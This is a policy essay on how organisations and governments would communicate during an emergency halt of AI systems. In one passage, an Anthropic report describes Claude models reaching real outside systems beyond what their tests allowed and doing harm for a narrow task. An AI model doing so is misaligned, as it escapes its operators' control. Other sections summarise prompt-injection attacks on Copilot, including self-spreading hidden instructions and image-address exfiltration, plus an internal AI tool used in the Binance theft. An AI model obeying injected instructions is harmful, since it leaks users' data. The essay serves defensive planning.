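Microsoft dealt with at least seven injection flaws in Copilot. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), a March record of one of them, lists no exploitation. SearchLeak followed in June. It exposed emails and authentication codes, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), and an attacker might use the codes to sign in elsewhere. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another flaw, which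 Microsoft patched in August. Both the June and August attacks used specially written web addresses.

On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click attacks that the research team at the network company Cato had found. One again sent the stolen data out through the address of an image. Microsoft had patched all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no case in which attackers had used them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

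The seventh is the exception, since Microsoft had only partly fixed it by late July. *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs* (McCann, 2026) reported that hidden instructions could copy themselves from one Word document to another when people used Copilot to edit them. A response team that shares its plan as a Word file could pass such instructions to everyone who needs the plan.

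Faisal (2026) reported in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the Cato researchers concluded "too little progress has been made". The return of the image trick more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak is better evidence for their view than the number of flaws, because more people are now looking for flaws. However, researchers found all of these flaws, and there is no public sign that an attacker used any of them first.

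*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. The finding doesn't show that any of the emails worked.

In July Microsoft (2026) introduced a filter that looks for injected instructions in incoming email and quarantines the clearest cases. It is on by default, but only for customers on certain plans. If an analyst forwards a sample of the attacker's text to warn colleagues during an attack, a filter like this might quarantine the warning.

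If a partial halt order covers the email filter's models but not the AI assistants, the assistants will go on reading email that is no longer checked for threats. Whoever carries out the order should therefore stop the assistants first.

For a response team, the simplest precaution is to turn off the AI assistant in the mailboxes and meetings the team uses during an incident, though this means some extra reading. Staff elsewhere in the company can keep using AI summaries but should open the original message before acting on any order.

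### The AI tool at Binance

Attackers used a company's internal AI tool in the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the sequence of events, based on Binance's report. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.

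In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fake company, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script on the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, then moved on to others.

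Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element of the hack. He said the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused credentials were all familiar, and that none of them required an AI model.

The public accounts don't cover what the tool was for or how the attackers used it. The attackers may have given it false instructions, or found that it had access to other engineers' computers and used that access directly. The theft is therefore weak evidence about email assistants and prompt injection, but better evidence that an internal AI tool can be a route from one employee's computer to another's that a response team might not think to close.

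As part of its recovery, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). A company in that position should also withdraw the AI tool's own credentials, because changing an employee's password may not affect an agent that signs in with its own account.

Pellworth's dependency trace has nine rows and now needs a tenth for AI. For each channel, the new row should list any model that reads or changes what passes over it, the account the model uses, what that account can access, and what happens to the channel when the model stops.

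### When AI and email share a host

Even a channel that doesn't use AI could go down in a halt if it runs in the same place as the models. Microsoft and Google each sell email, meetings and an AI assistant as one package, with one login. A smaller supplier may rent space for its messaging service in a cloud region that also hosts AI models, and its customers may not know.

Whether email keeps working depends on how someone stops the AI. If the supplier refuses requests to the models, only the AI features stop working. Large models mostly run on specialised chips, while email runs on ordinary servers, so a supplier could also turn off the machines with those chips and leave email running. But email and AI both go down if an operator cuts the power to a whole data centre, or if an order covers buildings instead of models. Both also go down if an administrator can't tell which accounts belong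 to AI agents and disables the login system to be safe.

Suppliers can move email to another region if that region has spare capacity. Suppose a service runs in three regions, each using 60 percent of its capacity. If one closes, the other two can take over its work and will run at 90 percent. If two close, the last would need 180 percent of its capacity and would probably fail too. Microsoft's email outage in November involved a milder combination of reduced capacity and redirected traffic.

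Logging in may depend on AI too. Many sign-in services use a machine-learning model to flag suspicious attempts, such as those from a new device or country. If a halt covers that model, the service has to either let everyone in with fewer checks or ask everyone for extra proof, while thousands of people are trying to sign in to find out what is going on.

Pellworth can easily test part of this. Its administrator can turn off the AI features for a week while staff note what they miss. The test would show whether anyone still knows how to arrange a meeting without an agent. It wouldn't show whether email would keep working if the supplier shut down a region, because the supplier's servers would be running normally all week. Pellworth has to ask the supplier about that or assume email would stop.

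### The case for using AI in an emergency

AI can still help responders in some emergencies. For example, NERC recommended in 2013 that advisories be filtered and consolidated, and a language model can do that kind of work in minutes.

Suppose 300 messages reach Pellworth in the first hour of a ransomware attack, and ten of them are urgent. A person who spends 30 seconds on each message reads 120 in that hour and finds, on average, four of the urgent ones. If a model first picks out 40 messages, including nine of the urgent ones, the same person can read those in 20 minutes. The remaining 40 minutes are enough to read 80 of the other 260 messages, which gives about a three in ten chance of finding the tenth. The model misses one urgent message, but a person working alone misses six on average, so refusing to use the model would be the worse choice.

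The figures in the example are invented, and an attacker could change them. Someone who knows a model sorts the mail can send hundreds of messages written to look urgent, or try to inject an instruction telling the model to ignore a particular sender. The person should therefore always spend some time on messages the model did not pick out, as in the example.

Translation is another good use. If a warehouse manager and the engineer share no language, a rough translation now is likely to be more useful than a perfect one from an interpreter who arrives at noon. A short order with fixed wording is still safer if Pellworth has it professionally translated beforehand and printed on the cards.

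Much of the danger comes from what the assistant can access and do. An assistant that works on copies of the messages, with no internet connection and no permission to send, delete or book anything, can still make mistakes, but it can't forward the response plan to a stranger or cancel a meeting. Small models can summarise and translate on a laptop, so the assistant needn't depend on a cloud region either. Pellworth could keep such a laptop with its satellite phones.

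In an AI halt, the order might cover that laptop. Even if it doesn't, people stopping AI systems because they no longer trust them may have good reason to distrust this one. They would then have to read all 300 messages themselves, so an organisation planning for a halt should work out how many extra readers it would need and who they would be.

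## Coordinating an AI halt without relying on AI

Pellworth's administrator can switch off the company's own AI assistants without phoning anyone. Stopping the models behind those assistants takes more people, and the number depends on who is stopping what.

Suppose a developer discovers at three in the morning that one of its models is breaking into other companies' computers. The engineer on duty has to reach someone who can approve a shutdown and the people who run each copy of the model. Customers may be using one copy while others are in training, in the company's internal tools or with outside testers. All of these people work for the company or have a contract with it, so a code word is enough to prove identity, and the job could take only minutes.

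Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw that several companies' coding agents share. Each company can stop only its own agents, but they should all stop at about the same time so that the criminals can't switch to those still running. Customers can switch too, which gives each company a reason to wait for its rivals to stop first. The people who need to talk may not have each other's phone numbers. A stranger who calls at night and asks a company to withdraw its main product will sound like a fraudster. The company's lawyers may also worry that an agreement between competitors would break competition law.

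In the largest kind of halt, governments order cloud providers to cut off AI computing, including in data centres abroad. Officials have to reach the providers' duty managers, the developers whose models run there, their counterparts in other countries, and any hospitals that would lose services they rely on. Each provider will want a written order that is valid where the machines are and a way to check that it is real, so a code word won't be enough.

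| | One company stops one model | Several companies stop a class of models | Governments cut off AI computing across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be reached | An approver, the operators of each copy, the host, outside testers | A decision-maker, a lawyer and an operator at each company, and their hosts | Officials or courts in each country, cloud duty managers, developers, essential services |
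| How fast | Minutes | About an hour, and nearly together | Hours, with a warning to essential services first |
| Proof of authority | A code word from someone the company has authorised | Call-back to a contact recorded in advance | A signed order valid in that country, plus call-back |
| Would ordinary tools survive? | Probably, unless staff tools run on that model | Email and phones probably would, but filters, summaries and scheduling agents might stop one after another | Doubtful if email shares the data centres, and no if the order extends to networks |

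The times are rough judgements. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses similar levels, with automatic circuit-breakers for a single facility, a country or the world. These can work without a phone call, just as a stock exchange can halt trading without first ringing every broker. But Gruetzemacher considers them generally unsuitable for the most drastic shutdowns, because a false alarm would do so much harm. Someone would have to decide on those shutdowns and tell others. Gruetzemacher's stronger measures also include shutting down networks, which would cut off the responders' own email and internet calls.

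### What is on record by December 2026

Companies can already stop their own models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that they have revoked or restricted access after comparatively minor incidents, and that computing providers can suspend access to hardware. But in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They urged developers to define how staff should escalate a problem and to hold regular training exercises.

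Some companies do rehearse in private. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe involving AI. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so it may not have tested whether staff can be reached by phone at night. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections or even power. If they are right, a halt might have to begin after the attack has already disabled ordinary communication channels.

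On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious "AI control incidents", but they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text doesn't specify who would send an alert, over which channel, or how the recipient would check it.

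The alerts would also miss some of the governments and companies that matter most. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and Microsoft is the only one of the three largest cloud companies that did. An alert system would also need one current list of members, and the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch version, published a day later, names nine countries and nine companies. Canada described its list as open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra countries but not why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch version.

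Members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government refused in September, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

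On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. The first would ensure that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and the second would have developers report incidents quickly. The other two cover independent checks and beneficial use. The announcement doesn't mention a communications plan. A separate British bill would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, which is useful for investigators but far too slow for a halt.

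The same announcement gives a small indication of how long it takes to reach the heads of AI companies. Burnham spoke to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a Saturday and expected to speak to OpenAI's "in the coming days". Nobody was treating those calls as an emergency, and he would presumably have reached OpenAI faster in one, but a halt can't depend on whether a chief executive is available.

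American proposals are no further along. Two congressmen introduced a bill in July to let the federal government shut down rogue models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). More proposals followed in California and Congress in November. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI counts three proposals then under discussion, none yet law, and asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures they assume.

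Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, recommends diplomatic back-channels modelled on the "red phones" of the Cold War, along with networks that let experts in different countries talk directly. A red phone would help two governments agree on a halt, but they would still have to reach the AI companies.

As of early December 2026, no government, developer or cloud provider appears to have published a communications plan for an AI halt. Some may have private plans, and they would have good reason to keep the phone numbers secret. They could still announce that they have a contact directory and how often they test it.

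### The nearest public exercise

No public exercise appears to have tested such a plan either. The closest is a tabletop exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. They played senior US officials advising the president about a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

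*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in all four runs rated the US government's ability to shut down vulnerable machines as poor. All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up before a crisis, and they recommended responses that would require large-scale coordination with companies and other countries. But only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary channels unreliable. That group wanted a secure and trusted alternative.

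One group in four is weak evidence about how likely the problem is, particularly since RAND wrote the scenario, but it does suggest that experienced people can plan a response without asking how they would communicate it. The format made that question easy to overlook, because each exercise lasted two hours and began with the committee already assembled. RAND could test this by starting the next exercise with the players at home and giving them a list of phone numbers.

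### A halt order at two in the morning

Suppose a government has clear legal power to halt a class of AI agents, and the models behind those agents also run many office tools. Three developers (Alder, Birch and Cedar) make the models, and four cloud providers (North, South, East and West) host them. At 02:00 a duty official receives a signed order to halt all the agents.

She starts with her ordinary tools. An AI assistant turns the order into an email, which she sends to all seven companies. North's filter holds the message because an unknown sender demanding an immediate shutdown looks like fraud. At Alder, an assistant shortens the email to a request to "review agent deployments", and the manager goes back to sleep. The official calls Cedar, where an AI phone agent offers to open a support ticket.

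She then asks her scheduling agent to arrange a video call for 02:45. Birch has read the email properly and stops its models at 02:20. The scheduling agent runs on one of those models, so it stops too, after inviting only four of the seven companies. At 02:45, the manager from West can't follow the discussion because the automatic translation has stopped working. South then closes the data centre that hosts the video service, and the call drops.

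| Step | Does it depend on a system being halted? | What happens when that system stops or makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the email | Yes | The official writes it herself, or has to check a draft from a model she is trying to stop |
| Sending it | Not on a model, but possibly on a shared data centre | Email continues unless its host shuts down |
| Filtering it | Yes | The order sits in quarantine |
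| Summarising it | Yes | The recipient reads a weaker request |
| Reaching someone by phone | Yes, where an AI agent answers | Nobody at the company hears the call |
| Arranging the meeting | Yes | Some companies have an invitation and others don't |
| Translating and taking notes | Yes | Some people can't follow, and there is no record |
| Holding the video call | Yes, through the shared data centre | Everyone loses contact |
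| Compiling replies into a status report | Yes | The official counts replies by hand, or trusts a halted class of model to report its own halt |

Some of these tools fail only because the halt is working. When Birch complied, the government lost the scheduling agent it was using to reach the others, and the meeting ended when South promptly complied. If the official had checked each tool at 01:55, they would all have worked.

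The example deliberately combines more failures than most organisations would suffer in one night. If the order covered only a specialised coding agent, most entries in the table would change to "no".

With a PACE plan, the official starts with the telephone. Each company has already named three people who can carry out an order, with numbers on two carriers, and has enrolled them in person. Having three contacts matters more here than in Pellworth's phone tree, where reaching 149 of 155 people was a good result, because a halt has to reach every company. If each contact answers 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, one contact per company gives a 21 percent chance of reaching all seven companies (0.8⁷). Two contacts per company raise the chance to 75 percent, and three raise it to 95 percent.

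At 02:05 two officials start calling, while a third answers call-backs. Each call takes three minutes. The caller gives a one-time code word, the number of a printed order, and the times when the order takes effect and the first meeting starts. The recipient then calls the government desk back and repeats the order, which takes another two minutes. If everyone answers, the third official finishes the last call-back at 02:22.

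At 02:30 all seven join a telephone conference run by a supplier that doesn't use any of the four clouds. A roll call takes about a minute. The manager from West has a copy of the order that a translator prepared months earlier. The halt takes effect at 03:00. At a second meeting at 03:30, each company names the person who checked that the agents had stopped and explains how they checked, and an official writes it down.

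| Step | Channel | When to leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Calls to named contacts, and a telephone conference every hour at half past | None of a company's three contacts has answered within 10 minutes, or an unknown person joins the conference |
| Alternate | A messaging group on separate phones, hosted outside the four clouds | No reply within 10 minutes |
| Contingency | A satellite phone, for a company that has already received the order and then lost contact | The company misses its next half-hourly slot |
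| Emergency | A local liaison officer or police officer takes the printed order to the building | |

If a company has heard nothing, nobody there will be standing outside with a satellite phone, so officials skip the satellite call and send someone to the building. They must agree on this in advance with the local police, and probably with another government if the building is abroad.

The call-back takes two minutes for each company, and it is worth the delay. If a government issues one real halt order in ten years and hoaxers fake one every year, ten of the eleven calls are false, and obeying a false one could shut down tools that hospitals use. A company can reduce the risk of waiting by refusing new agent tasks as soon as it hears a valid code word, then stopping everything after the call-back.

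Companies also need to know what to do if they can't reach the government. Gruetzemacher suggests that protocols may be needed for defaulting to the most drastic measures, such as shutting down critical infrastructure, if nobody can reach the people who control it. But a carrier outage, like the one at Rogers in 2022, could also cut off contact. A much safer standing instruction would be to refuse new agent tasks, since a company could tolerate doing that by mistake for a few hours.

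Customers need to hear about the halt too. McEachran (2026) warned in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would speak to the public while false messages were flooding people's feeds. The government in the example could name a spokesperson and a radio station in advance.

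### Does the circular dependency matter?

An AI assistant with permission to read a mailbox may also read the messages about shutting it down. If the model is merely faulty, the worst result is probably a bad summary. But if people are shutting it down because they don't trust what it will do, they are revealing their plans to it, as Scattered Spider's victims did to the intruders who joined their calls.

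Models can have access to more systems than their developers expect. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A response team that is sure a model can't see its email could be mistaken in the same way.

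The incidents are good evidence that models can get into outside systems, but they give little support to the fear that a model would tamper with messages about its own halt. In an earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents reported by then to a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions.

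The investigation depended on AI for a more ordinary task, reading transcripts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Reading those at five minutes each would take one person about 767,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work. If Anthropic had halted every version of Claude, its investigators would have lost their main way of reviewing transcripts while they were trying to find out what Claude had done.

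Other developers may be in a similar position. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. A developer could keep another company's model for investigations, as long as the halt didn't cover that model too.

Sceptics can reply that most halts would be local, that email and telephones work without AI, and that the harder limits are legal authority and willingness. The best support for the point about authority is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. If the companies didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. A good telephone directory also wouldn't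 settle who would order a shutdown, what it would cover or when it would be justified, all of which remain unclear according to *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026).

Sceptics of out-of-band communications are mostly right when one company is stopping one model, because the company already has the authority and its staff can ring each other. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, after its first search, run by an AI agent, had missed the relevant transcripts. Better emergency communications would have shortened that seven-month delay by only a few minutes. The exception is a developer whose chat, alerts and on-call system all run on the model it wants to stop, and it can prepare for that by printing a list of phone numbers.

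Relying on AI to coordinate a halt matters more when several companies have to stop at once, since each one that complies may disable a tool the others are using. Unwillingness is still the bigger obstacle, because a company that stops voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't. But poor communications make reluctance easier to hide, because a company that would rather wait can plausibly claim that the message was quarantined. Once a call-back and a roll call have confirmed that it got the message, it has to refuse openly.

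The first problem with a cross-border order to cloud providers is legal authority. Britain's objection to a national kill switch applies here, since an order that reaches only domestic data centres may achieve little. But using legal authority also requires communication, and ordinary communication tools are least likely to keep working in this case. If the order goes through the courts, someone has to reach a judge, a government lawyer and the company's lawyer at night, and send them documents they can trust.

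A halt needs both legal authority and working communications. Suppose officials have a 20 percent chance of getting a valid order in time, a 21 percent chance of reaching all seven companies with one contact each, and a 90 percent chance that the companies then comply. The halt would succeed about 4 percent of the time.

| Change | Chance that the halt succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| A better law raises the chance of a valid order to 60% | 11% |
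| Three contacts at each company instead of one | 17% |
| Both | 51% |

The odds of reaching the companies come from the earlier example. The other inputs are invented, and different ones could easily make the law more important than the contacts. But because the chances multiply, a new law would help much less if officials couldn't deliver the order, and a good directory would achieve little without a law or willing companies.

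Even if most halts would be local, that may be a poor guide to planning. Gruetzemacher thinks that if restricting one data centre were not enough to contain an incident, many would probably need restricting, rather than just two or three. If so, most halts would need a few phone calls within one company, the rare exception would need dozens across several countries, and there would be few mid-sized halts to practise on.

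Lawmakers could create a contact list before they settle the legal questions, which may take years, or agree on what would justify a halt. They could require each large developer and cloud provider to name three contacts and answer one unannounced call a month. NERC already requires grid operators to test their alternative channels monthly.
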